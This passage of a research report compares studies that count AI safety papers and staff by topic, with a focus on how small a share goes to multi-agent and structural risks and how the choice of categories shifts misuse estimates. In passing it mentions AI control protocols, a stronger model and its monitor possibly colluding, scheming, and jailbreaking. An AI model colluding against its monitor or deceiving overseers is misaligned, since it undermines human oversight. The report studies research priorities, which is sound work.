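The tracker's creators also searched the papers for links to safety organisations and funders. They found links for five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. They searched for a fixed list of organisations and estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations. Even so, most of the growth has come from outside the established safety community. Critch's complaint was mainly about people already thinking technically about extinction, who probably wrote only a minority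 of these papers.

### Ten conferences and a lower count

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, did a similar analysis of 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025. They covered the tracker's three conferences and seven more: one on AI in general, three on language processing and three on ethics and society. Their analysis addressed a different claim of neglect, that safety research ignores racial harm. They found that 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and none named Black communities.

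They first used a language model to sort the papers into four classes much like the tracker's, keeping any paper when it was unclear whether it belonged in safety or ethics. This produced 3,172 possible safety papers. A related model then rated how central safety was to each one, removed those in which it was only a side note, and assigned a main topic to each of the remaining 2,182.

The two analyses agree fairly well on how fast safety research grew, but less well on its topics. Silva and Oduro found that safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while the tracker's figures for the same years are 0.7% and 6.1%.

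| Main topic | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work too hard to check directly) | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
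| Multi-agent safety | 45 (1.9%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1.2%) | 37 (1.7%) |
| Policy and governance | 26 (1.1%) | 21 (1.0%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 (0.3%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| All other topics | 152 (6.5%) | 152 (7.0%) |
| Total | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Multi-agent safety's share in the tracker is twice its share in Silva and Oduro's count. One possible reason is that the tracker includes 2026. The two analyses cover nearly the same papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2020 and 2025, and Silva and Oduro found only 19 multi-agent papers across their ten conferences. If the models had labelled the shared papers the same way, at least 26 of the tracker's 45 multi-agent papers would come from other years, nearly all from 2026, because the tracker has only nine safety papers from 2019. The multi-agent share in the tracker would then have risen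 from at most 1.4% in 2020–2025 to about 2.6% in 2026.

That would be a substantial increase, but there is good reason to doubt that the models labeled the papers the same way. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022. In Silva and Oduro's analysis, more than half of the safety papers from 2020 were about understanding models, and one of their rules classified robustness research on narrow image models as reliability rather than safety. With disagreements this large about major topics, a difference of 26 papers on a minor one could easily come from how each model classified borderline papers.

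### When a share falls and the number rises

Silva and Oduro also found that research on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. Research on attacking, testing and constraining them, most of it on language models, rose from 18% to 60% over the same period. Agent foundations, to which Critch gave his highest neglect score, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

The number of agent foundations papers at these conferences rose slightly, from six in 2020 to about eight in 2025. Silva and Oduro write that the subject "almost disappeared", which is true only of its share of papers, because papers on other topics increased far more.

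For these trends, Silva and Oduro combined the topics into seven groups and put multi-agent safety together with scalable oversight. Oversight accounts for 113 of the 132 papers in that group, so the group's trend mostly reflects oversight research. Subtracting the other groups leaves only 3 of the 34 safety papers from 2020 for multi-agent safety, oversight, policy, strategy and AI welfare combined, so at most 3 were about multi-agent safety. By 2025 about 90 papers were left for these topics, but their share had fallen from 9% to roughly 7%. With only 34 papers in 2020, that fall is very weak evidence of a real decline.

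### Checking the labels

A language model can misread an abstract, so Silva and Oduro repeated both steps with a model from another family, Gemma 4, on samples of 400 and 454 papers. They reported how often the two models agreed, along with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. On whether a paper belonged in safety or ethics at all, the models agreed 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. On whether the concern was central enough to keep the paper, they agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46. Most papers passed this test, so two models that passed nearly everything would often agree without judging well. (A kappa of 0.46 implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement.)

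One of the two researchers then reviewed 131 labels on which the models disagreed and agreed with the original model on 96 of them (73%). The original model did worse on the first step, where the researcher agreed with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases. In all 18, the original model had kept a paper that it should have dropped, such as one on game theory that used fairness only as an example. Silva and Oduro had designed the first step to err toward keeping papers and the second to remove those that didn't belong.

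These checks support the overall count of safety papers, but they hardly test the multi-agent label. The models agreed on a paper's group of topics 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83. But multi-agent safety and oversight are in the same group, so confusing them would not count as a disagreement. The sample also contained only about 100 safety papers, of which about one would be expected to be on multi-agent safety. If the model wrongly labelled just 1% of the other 2,163 safety papers as multi-agent, that would produce about 22 papers, more than the 19 it found. It could also have missed a similar number of multi-agent papers.

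Both analyses count each paper under a single topic, which probably makes the multi-agent figures too low. A paper on how a malicious message spreads through a team of AI agents could go under red-teaming, and one on collusion between a model and its monitor could go under control or oversight.

The result also depends on how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who had classified many of the same papers using a broader definition that includes robustness and verification. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety research, Silva and Oduro's model classified 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning.

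Silva and Oduro chose their narrower definition because it matches the one in AI companies' safety frameworks. It covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk from highly capable systems. They note that the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large international group of researchers, also includes systemic risks. Under the narrower definition, a paper on how competition weakens safety testing might not count as safety research, which partly explains why they found so little structural work.

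### Harm to people and society

Silva and Oduro also recorded whether each abstract mentioned any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, even in a single sentence. Only 246 of the 2,182 safety papers (11.3%) did, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. The proportion of safety papers hardly changed as the field grew, from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025.

This figure does not measure structural research. An abstract that mentions discrimination by a chatbot would count, though the harm may come from one badly trained model. Catastrophic risk on its own would not count, so the figure might leave out a paper about an arms race that could end in disaster. The definitions also lower the figure, because the model generally classified papers on social bias as ethics before anyone counted harms among the safety papers.

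Only 2% of interpretability papers mentioned harm to people, compared with 22% of red-teaming papers and 46% of the 13 papers on auditing. Someone who studies how a model represents a concept may have no particular harm in mind, and the work might help against misalignment, misuse or ordinary errors. Of the safety abstracts, 37% did not describe any harm. Anyone counting papers by threat model has to guess the purpose of these papers or leave them out.

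About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, such as benchmark scores. Only 1.1% included a study of people, 0.8% drew on systems in actual use and 0.4% audited a system. This limits what the papers can show about structural risk. Researchers can study competition with a mathematical model or a simulation, but to find out whether it changes what companies and governments do, they need evidence about those organizations, which very little of this research collects.

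### Misuse

The tracker has no single topic for misuse, which is spread over red-teaming, safeguards and several others. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) instead searched for words connected with particular harms in the titles and abstracts of papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the main language-processing conferences from 2022 to 2025. Their malicious-use category covers cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

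Malicious use was the third most common of Chalkidis and Søgaard's five areas, with substantially fewer papers than either information hazards (mainly false or misleading output) or discrimination and hate speech. Violent, sexual or illegal content came fourth. Threats to users' minds, such as addiction and the loss of skills through relying on AI, came last, with 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025. This last area is the one they consider neglected.

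They also looked at the reports that seven AI developers published alongside their models. Malicious use appeared in early reports and continued to appear in later ones, and cyberattacks and weapons received more attention in the last two years of the period. This fits the rise of red-teaming in Silva and Oduro's figures, although people also red-team models to find faults unrelated to malicious users.

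Keyword counts are crude, and Chalkidis and Søgaard say they were interested in broad trends, not precise numbers. They checked the matches in company reports by hand but had far too many papers to do the same, so they tried to choose more specific terms, such as "child abuse" instead of "child". Their count of misuse research is probably too low because their list treats "jailbreak" as a general safety word. A paper on getting around a model's safeguards might not count as malicious use unless it also mentioned something like cyberattacks or weapons.

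They found about 600 safety papers in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025, an increase from 9% to 12% of all papers. Over the same years, safety's share in the tracker rose from 1% to 6%. The conferences differ somewhat, but safety's share probably grew less in their count mainly because their wider definition includes keywords such as "risk" and "adversarial attack", which were already common in machine learning before most people used the phrase "AI safety".

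### Journal papers and the breadth of the field

Conference counts leave out journals, which matter more in engineering, philosophy and the social sciences. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term connected with designing, training, operating or removing a system. They added papers by following citations from 11 influential works. This gave 2,783 papers, and they kept 383 after reading them.

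They sorted these papers by the source of the risk. From most to least common, the eight types were:

- noise and outliers in data
- lack of monitoring
- system misspecification
- lack of control enforcement
- unsafe exploration
- adversarial attacks
- changing conditions
- undesirable behaviour

None of the eight is about interaction among AI systems, though they do mention research on training several agents to cooperate safely in their account of methods. They also classify some research on "systemic safety" (whether a system is safe in its wider setting) under control enforcement.

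Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue persuasively from this literature that AI safety is much broader than its reputation as a field about human extinction. But most of that breadth consists of engineering problems, such as classifiers that fail on unusual data and robots that try dangerous actions while learning. A field can cover many kinds of failure in single systems and still include little research on several systems together or on competition among their makers.

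The search would also have missed some of the most relevant work. It found papers on collusion or cooperation only if they used one of the three safety words. Papers whose contribution was specific to one area of application were then excluded. An economist's study of pricing algorithms at German petrol stations could be left out on both grounds, although it is among the better evidence that algorithms belonging to different owners can harm the public.

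### Several labels for each paper

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extended this collection to 1,780 safety papers by adding preprints and other work, up to July 2025, from 35 organisations and from individual researchers. It compared these with 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences. One author read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three labels for the risks it addressed, from a list of 56.

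| Label | Safety papers | Share of 1,780 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal conflicts between agents | 66 | 3.7% |
| Miscoordination between agents | 66 | 3.7% |
| Social dilemmas and coercive behaviour | 42 | 2.4% |
| Collusion in markets or through hidden messages | 6 | 0.3% |
| Accumulative systemic risks | 114 | 6.4% |
| Jailbreaking | 82 | 4.6% |
| New or more effective cyberattacks | 40 | 2.2% |
| Design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | 21 | 1.2% |
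| Political destabilisation and AI-assisted coups | 20 | 1.1% |
| Lack of interpretability (for comparison) | 132 | 7.4% |

The percentages assume that the counts cover only the safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not say so, and one of them also labelled all 3,555 papers with a combined list of safety and ethics risks, but their other figures make it very likely. They report that 12.27% of the 3,373 papers that engage little with the other field, about 414, address noise and outliers. The table of safety risks has only 339 entries for that group, even though a paper can account for more than one entry, so the table cannot include both fields.

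The same paper may appear in several rows, so the rows can't simply be added up. Goal conflicts, miscoordination and collusion together have 138 entries, which represent anywhere from 66 papers (3.7% of the total) if the labels overlap as much as possible to 138 papers (7.8%) if no paper has more than one of them. Including social dilemmas raises the upper limit to 10.1% and leaves the lower limit unchanged. A range of 4% to 8% is reasonable for multi-agent risk. It includes the 6% or 7% from the 2021 donor review and is well above the 1% or 2% from the conference counts.

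Multiple labels explain part of the difference, and so does the choice of papers. The 35 organisations include the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Center on Long-Term Risk and a research group on autonomous agents, all of which do a lot of multi-agent work. A different list could have given a noticeably different share. One person also assigned the labels, without an independent check.

The 114 papers on accumulative systemic risks are the closest count of structural research here. The label suggests harm that builds up across society, which only partly overlaps with structural risk because harm can accumulate without changing anyone's incentives. Still, their 6.4% share is several times the 1.5% for policy and strategy in the tracker.

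Some structural work also appears under ethics, and a count of only what researchers call safety would miss it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's ethics table has 75 entries for companies' capture of governance and regulation and 64 for a lack of global coordination. Both subjects fit the definition of structural risk quite well. If that table covers only the ethics papers, as the safety table seems to cover only the safety ones, these are 4.2% and 3.6% of the 1,775 ethics papers.

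Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also examined 163 papers from AI safety or AI ethics that seriously engage with the other field or try to combine the two. They used a language model to identify the main themes. The rarest theme, found in only six papers, was that making each AI system safe does not make a group of them safe. About one in seven papers discussed how races between developers undermine safety.

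### What these venues leave out

Both the tracker and Silva and Oduro's count include only papers accepted by particular conferences, and Silva and Oduro used only the main tracks. Both counts exclude workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts. Neither covers AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems, or the economics and political science journals that publish much of the research on competition and arms control. The counts therefore probably miss a larger share of multi-agent and structural research than of interpretability research, which is well suited to machine-learning conferences.

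Not all of these missing papers would count as safety research. Most papers at a multi-agent conference are about getting agents to perform well, and a reader would have to judge which ones bear on safety. Still, the conference counts are best treated as low estimates of how much relevant research exists. They are more reliable as evidence that few people in mainstream machine learning who describe their work as safety research have made multi-agent risk their main subject.

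Peer review also delays results. *Aligning AI Teams* and *Worse Together*, the experiments on groups of agents described earlier, both appeared in November 2026, after the latest conferences in the tracker. If a conference accepts them, a count like this one will probably list them as 2027 papers. A model that classifies papers by title and abstract alone could then put *Aligning AI Teams* under alignment training.

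## Yearly lists of research agendas since 2023

A yearly list of research agendas is the best public source on how many people work on a topic, which paper counts don't measure. It gives a rough staffing estimate for most of its entries. The third and latest edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, appeared in mid-December 2025, and there was no 2026 edition by early December 2026. One of the compilers said they were thinking of updating the list continuously instead of once a year.

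The compilers themselves call the lists "shallow." They are not specialists in most of the subjects, and they spent about two hours on each entry in 2025, up from one hour in 2024.

### How the compilers make the lists

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* describes an agenda as an abstraction that can span many papers and organisations. Work can be grouped into an agenda because it has similar methods or aims, or a common leader or circle of collaborators. The same person or paper can appear under several agendas. The 2025 edition has about 70. Some are well organised, such as Anthropic's work on tracing circuits inside models. Others have no leader, such as "iterative alignment", which means improving a model by training it on judgements of its output.

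The search for agendas has become much wider. For the first edition, in 2023, the compilers included an agenda if they had heard of it and at least one person had worked on it recently. They did not look for academics who described their work in other terms. For the second, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), they also searched conferences and preprints, and included whatever they judged relevant.

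In 2025 the compilers collected more than 3,000 links, including every preprint that mentioned "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. A language model first filtered and sorted the links, and the compilers then checked and reclassified the results by hand. Like the keyword searches described earlier, this search could easily have missed papers on collusion or bargaining between AI systems.

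Some errors got through. The company AE Studio pointed out that the three papers listed in its entry had invented titles, although the links led to real work. The compilers corrected the entry.

The reviews do not explain how the compilers estimate staffing. Most estimates are wide ranges, such as 1–10 or 10–50 full-time equivalents (FTE). Researchers sometimes correct them in the comments. For example, the leader of a small theory group said that it had averaged two people over 2024. The estimate for iterative alignment fell from more than 1,000 in 2024 to more than 500 "in some sense" in 2025. Half of these people are unlikely to have left, so the change probably reflects a different guess or definition.

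### From a theory entry to a section of its own

In the 2023 list, most of the multi-agent work was under "Understand cooperation", a subheading of the theory section, which had entries for two groups: the Center on Long-Term Risk and FOCAL, a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that studies game theory for AI. Another project, with four people, studied how language models interact, and the compilers put it with research on understanding existing models. By 2024 they had moved that project to a list of inactive work.

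The 2024 edition kept the cooperation heading and added an entry on pluralistic alignment, the attempt to represent more people and values in AI systems. The 2025 edition replaced the heading with "Multi-agent first", a top-level section alongside interpretability and evaluations.

| Edition | Heading | Entries | Estimated FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Understand cooperation (under theory) | 2 | 22 |
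| 2024 | Understand cooperation (under theory) | 3 | 21–110 |
| 2025 | Multi-agent first (top level) | 6 | 40–65 |

The totals were calculated for this report by adding up the compilers' estimates. The range for 2024 is wide enough to include the totals for both other years.

### What the 2025 section contains

| Agenda | Outputs | Estimated FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 12 | 10 |
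| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 12 | 10–15 |
| Aligning what? | 13 | 5–10 |
| Aligned to who? | 9 | 5–15 |
| Aligning to context | 8 | 5 |
| Aligning to the social contract | 8 | 5–10 |
| Total | 62 | 40–65 |

Arb Research says the whole list has about 800 links. The output counts beside the agendas add up to 772. The multi-agent section has 8% of these outputs, compared with 26% (202) for interpretability and 24% (183) for evaluations.

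Only the first two agendas in the table are mainly about aligning several AI systems, and together they have 24 outputs, or 3%. Sparse coding, a single interpretability technique for breaking a model's internal activity into simpler parts, has 44 outputs.

The other four agendas are mostly about human values and institutions. "Aligning to context" aims to fit an AI into the best existing human practices instead of giving it a separate list of goals. "Aligning to the social contract" tries to derive an AI's values from rules that citizens would agree on under ideal conditions. "Aligned to who?" looks for ways to take different cultures and communities into account. "Aligning what?" is the broadest, and treats markets, cultures and the competing drives within one AI as things that might need aligning.

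Much of this work could apply to a world with one AI system and many people, which Critch and Krueger call multi/single delegation. The work addresses their complaint that research ignored multiple stakeholders, but it does little about failures between AI systems.

Even the figure of 24 is imprecise. One of these outputs, *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, uses game theory to train a model. Another is a set of questions that tests how models reason about puzzles in decision theory. On the other hand, at least five papers elsewhere in the list have titles about interaction between agents, including *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, listed under evaluations, and *Playing repeated games with large language models*, listed under model values. Adding these five without removing any gives 29 outputs, just under 4%.

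The section also lists at least three papers under two of its six agendas, so it has at most 59 different outputs. One of these papers, *Distributional AGI Safety*, is under both "Tools for aligning multiple AIs" and "Aligning what?".

### Multi-agent staff and the size of the field

The two agendas on aligning several AIs together have an estimated 20 to 25 FTE, if the compilers divided people's time correctly. Seven of the nine people named under the tools agenda, including Critch and Hammond, are also named under the theory agenda. If the compilers counted these people fully in both places, the real total could be closer to 10 or 15. All ten people and groups named under "Aligning what?" also appear under the theory agenda, so the section's total of 40 to 65 could be too high for the same reason.

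Turning these numbers into a share requires an estimate of the whole technical field. Adding up the ranges for all the agendas in the 2025 edition gives about 1,140 to 2,870 FTE. This sum treats "100+" as 100 and does not correct for any double counting. It leaves out iterative alignment, as well as a few agendas with no estimate, such as debate and agent foundations.

Longterm Wiki's *Technical AI Safety Research* gives a much lower figure of more than 500 researchers in the field, in a machine-written summary from January 2026. The summary lists six major agendas, none of them multi-agent, so the total may not include researchers who work on multi-agent risks.

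| Estimate of the field | Size | All six agendas | The two on several AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of Arb Research's low estimates | 1,140 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sum of Arb Research's high estimates | 2,870 | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Longterm Wiki | 500+ | at most 8–13% | at most 4–5% |

The first two rows are more reliable because the same people made the multi-agent estimates and all the others, presumably in a similar way. These rows suggest that between 1% and 2% of the field's technical staff work on aligning several AIs. Including the 500 or more people in iterative alignment would lower that share.

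The whole section has 8% of the outputs but only 2% to 4% of the staff. One reason may be that large company teams publish little for their size. "Safeguards", which covers filters and monitors that block harmful uses of a model, has more than 100 FTE and six outputs, while "Tools for aligning multiple AIs" has 10 to 15 FTE and 12 outputs. A count of outputs therefore probably overstates how much of the field's effort goes to multi-agent work. The figures don't measure productivity, because the compilers list only some of each agenda's outputs.

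### Which problems the agendas might help to solve

The compilers also tagged agendas with the problems that each might help to solve if it succeeded. They took the problems from a 2023 list by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives the number of agendas for each of the 13 problems. An agenda can have several tags. These are the counts for six of them:

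| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training carry over wrongly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 |
| The transition to advanced AI must be fair and sane | 4 |
| Someone else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |

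The gap between 29 and 3 is weaker evidence for the neglect claim than it looks. The last problem is the only one of the 13 directly about competition, but the compilers wrote in the 2024 edition that this problem and the one about a fair transition were largely outside the review's scope, and warned that these tags would be rare and unreliable.

The three agendas with the rival-deployment tag are also a poor sample of research on competition. One is about protecting training data from tampering, and another is about preventing people from removing the safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Both mainly concern malicious users. The third, AE Studio's, is more clearly connected to competition. Its goal is to find methods that make a system both safer and more capable, which a company could adopt without falling behind its rivals.

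None of the three is in the multi-agent section. The four agendas tagged with the problem of a fair transition, however, are all there.

Dalrymple's list of problems does not include conflict, collusion or failed coordination between AI systems. The closest problem, which has three agendas, is that people may be unable to negotiate meaningfully with a superintelligence. The compilers therefore had no suitable tag for the two agendas on aligning several AIs. They tagged both as addressing misgeneralised goals, fooled supervisors and hacked software, so the counts of 29 and 26 include work that critics call neglected.

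The tags can also change from year to year. Pluralistic alignment had the rival-deployment tag in 2024, but the closest agenda in 2025, "Aligned to who?", does not have it. Pluralistic alignment shared an entry with collective intelligence, and a researcher who works on collective intelligence commented in 2024 that this work was aimed directly at both rival deployment and a fair transition, but was "not really" technical AI safety.

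### What the lists leave out

The 2025 edition defines AI safety as technical work to prevent future systems from having large unintended negative effects. This definition excludes misuse, because someone intends the harm. The compilers also exclude policy, strategy, resilience and indirect risk, which together cover most structural research. The lists can therefore test only the multi-agent part of the claim that research has neglected multi-agent and structural risks.

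Some excluded subjects appear in the list anyway. *Gradual Disempowerment*, as clear a case of structural research as any in the list, is under "Aligned to who?". The paper describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over their roles.

Three of the list's agendas are at least partly about preventing misuse: safeguards, tests of whether models could help someone build biological or chemical weapons, and protections for open-weight models. Together they have only 17 outputs but about 120 to 250 FTE, again treating "100+" as 100. Not all of this effort is directed at misuse, because some of the safeguards work is meant to catch a model's own misbehaviour. Still, although the review is meant to ignore misuse, it appears to list several times as many people working on preventing it as on aligning multiple AIs.

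Because the lists leave out governance, an organisation that moves from technical work to policy disappears from them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this move, and the 2024 edition describes it as a governance organisation that is now out of scope. The same edition notes that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, had made governance research its top recommendation after ranking technical safety work first for four years. If many people followed that advice, structural research could have grown considerably without any change in these lists.

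### More work, new categories or a wider search

The compilers created the multi-agent section partly because they saw a real trend that many newcomers to the field were treating interaction between agents as the starting point. But they also reorganised the list in 2025, defining agendas more by type of solution and less by prominent people. Some of the work in the section is older work under a new heading.

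*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, from April 2024, moved from iterative alignment in the 2024 edition to "Aligning to context", in the multi-agent section, in the 2025 edition. Research on how smaller agents combine into larger ones also moved, from a heading on understanding agency to "Aligning what?".

Counting relevant outputs regardless of heading gives a fairer comparison of the two years. The 2024 edition lists six outputs from the Center on Long-Term Risk and FOCAL, plus five under red-teaming with titles about collusion or combining several models. Together these are 11 of about 300 links, or just under 4%. The equivalent count for 2025 is 29 of 772, also just under 4%. Both counts are small and rely largely on titles, so they could miss a modest change in either direction, but they don't show the sudden rise that a new top-level section might suggest.

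The number of multi-agent outputs rose from 11 to 29, but the length of the whole list also more than doubled. Arb Research explains the longer list by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown", and estimates the field's growth at around 20% a year. At that rate, a search as thorough as the one in 2024 would have found about 360 links in 2025, and the wider search would account for the other 440 or so. The same growth rate would have raised the number of multi-agent outputs from 11 to about 13, so most of the increase to 29 could also have come from the wider search.

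The staffing estimates don't show growth either. The two groups under the cooperation heading had 22 FTE in 2023, and the two agendas on aligning several AIs had 20 to 25 in 2025. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers everyone at two organisations and the second covers everyone working on two problems.

In 2025 the compilers no longer gave the Center on Long-Term Risk its own entry and named it only under an agenda on shaping the character of language models. Two of the five researchers named in its 2024 entry appear in 2025 under work on models' personas and on how narrow training can make a model broadly misaligned. They may still be trying to prevent conflict between AI systems, but the compilers organised the list by type of solution, so this work counts as research on single models.

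## How the choice of categories changes the result

The other counts, like Arb Research's, required deciding which category each piece of work belonged in, and the resulting estimates of the multi-agent share range from 0% to about 8%. Regrouping a single set of papers can change the misuse share from 0.1% to 36%.

### The sources side by side

| Source | Period | Unit | What counts as safety research | Labelling rule | Multi-agent share |
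|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute competition | 2015 | Dollars | Projects that won a safety grant | One label per project | 6.2% |
| Riedel and Deibel | 2016–2020 | Papers | Work motivated by the safety of transformative AI | One of two subject areas | Not measured |
| Donor review | 2021 | Write-ups | One reviewer's selection | One tag, then a recount by subject | 6–7% |
| LessWrong | Undated total | Posts | Anything tagged AI | Several tags, chosen by users | 0.2–4.3% |
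| Kirchner and colleagues | To 2022 | Posts and preprints | Alignment Forum posts and alignment preprints | One of five groups, by wording | No separate group |
| Delaney and colleagues | 2022 to mid-2024 | Company papers | Technical work against large-scale misuse and accidents | Best fit among 11 categories | 0% |
| Conference tracker | 2019–2026 | Papers | Work on advanced AI and misalignment | One of 17 topics, by language model | 1.9% |
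| Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | Conference papers | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | One main topic, by language model | 0.9% |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | To July 2025 | Papers | Broad, including engineering failures | Up to three of 56 risks, by one person | 4–8% |
| Arb Research | 2025 | Outputs | Technical work against large unintended harms | By agenda, with some repeats | 3–4% |
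| Arb Research | 2025 | Staff | As above | As above | 1–2% |

These figures don't form a trend because they cover different sets of work. The early ones cover one grant competition and one reviewer's reading, and several of the later ones cover company or conference papers. The difference between 6% in 2015 and 1% or 2% ten years later therefore doesn't show that multi-agent research fell as a share of the field.

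Some of the differences come from a single decision, such as whether to count outputs or staff in Arb Research's list, or which related tags to include on LessWrong.

The choice of organisations probably matters too, though nobody has measured its effect. The share of work on multi-agent and structural risks is high in the donor review and in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, which both covered specialist groups well, and low at the companies and the big conferences.

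A broader definition of safety research can lower the multi-agent share. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broader definition than Silva and Oduro did. Silva and Oduro's model classified slightly more of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as reliability than as safety, so counting both groups as safety would more than double the number of safety papers. If none of the reliability papers were about multi-agent risk, the multi-agent share would fall by more than half.

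### From 0.1% to 36% with the same papers

The conference tracker has no topic for misuse, so anyone estimating misuse's share has to choose which of the 17 topics to count. Each row below adds topics to those in the row above, and the last column shows the same calculation with Silva and Oduro's counts.

| Topics counted as misuse research | Tracker (2,328 papers) | Silva and Oduro (2,182 papers) |
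|---|---|---|
| Biorisk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
| Plus dangerous-capability evaluations | 58 (2.5%) | 12 (0.5%) |
| Plus red-teaming, adversarial robustness and safeguards | 841 (36.1%) | 685 (31.4%) |

Counting only biorisk papers as misuse research is the cautious choice. Biorisk is the only one of the 17 topics that names a harm people usually mean by misuse, so few of its papers are likely to be about anything else. But this gives only a lower limit. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks from published frameworks, and the current version of its database has 1,725. Biological weapons are a small part of its misuse category, which also covers propaganda, surveillance, cyberattacks, other weapons, fraud and targeted manipulation.

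Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. The argument for counting them as misuse research is that a developer can use the results to decide how much protection a model needs against malicious users. But the tests may also look for abilities that a misaligned system would need, such as deceiving people or copying itself. Slattery and colleagues put dangerous capabilities in a category outside misuse because the harm could come from malicious people, misaligned systems or a simple failure.

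The widest grouping assumes that an attack needs an attacker. Someone who jailbreaks a model usually wants help that its developer withheld. Red-teamers look for weaknesses that make this possible, and developers build safeguards against it. But red-teamers also look for other faults, and much research on adversarial robustness concerns attacks on an AI system, not attacks that use one. Slattery and colleagues put attacks on AI systems under privacy and security, separately from misuse. Excluding adversarial robustness alone would lower the tracker's figure from 36% to 23%.

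The true share is probably between 2.5% and 36%. The topic labels can't narrow that range, but reading some of the papers could. The last row of the table adds 783 papers from the tracker. Reading a random 200 of them and judging which are about misuse could show how much these 783 papers contribute to the overall share, to within about two percentage points, leaving aside any mistakes in judgement.

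### Methods and purposes

The misuse figures vary so much because most of the tracker's topics are methods, while a threat model is defined by what the research is meant to prevent. Interpretability is the largest example. Delaney and colleagues cite a project in which OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in an older model, GPT-2. Such explanations might help someone find deceptive reasoning, dangerous knowledge or an ordinary bug. Silva and Oduro's safety papers include an interpretability method for image generators that its creators applied to social bias.

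Removing knowledge from a model is similar. Delaney and colleagues describe a 2024 paper in which Li and colleagues located and disrupted a model's internal representations of dangerous concepts. The model's score on questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity fell almost to the level of guessing. This technique is mainly a defence against misuse, but it might also prevent a misaligned model from learning how people supervise it. Delaney and colleagues left out companies' work on removing personal information from models because it had less to do with large-scale risks. A paper's technique therefore doesn't determine its threat model, or even whether it counts as safety research.

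Silva and Oduro draw too strong a conclusion from topics of this kind. They say that only 28 safety papers (1.3%) are about catastrophic risk, the total for control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk. But by their own definition of safety research, many of the other 2,154 papers could also help prevent a catastrophe. The 1.3% includes only papers whose topic label names a catastrophic danger or a response to one.

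### Aims that a single label hides

A paper can address more than one threat. In a 2024 paper on AI control, Greenblatt and colleagues proposed having a weaker, trusted model screen code written by a stronger model that might be misaligned. Delaney and colleagues point out a multi-agent risk here, that the two models might collude. A scheme with one label per paper would classify the paper as control research and hide that risk.

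It would be fairly easy to find out how much multi-agent work is missed when each paper is counted under only one topic. Silva and Oduro's model could record a second topic for each paper, but their published counts use only the main one. Including the second topics would show how many papers address multi-agent risks besides the 19 that have them as their main topic. A paper with one paragraph on collusion would then count as much as a paper entirely about it, so a coder should also record how thoroughly a paper treats each topic.

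### Motive and content

Some compilers select papers by the researchers' motive and others by subject, which can produce different lists. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the paper on decision theory mentioned earlier, is in Riedel and Deibel's database because concern about transformative AI motivated it, but someone judging it by subject might well classify it as philosophy. *Melting Pot 2.0*, DeepMind's tests of how groups of agents cooperate, is plainly relevant to multi-agent risk, but a test of motive would probably exclude it, along with most other research on multi-agent learning.

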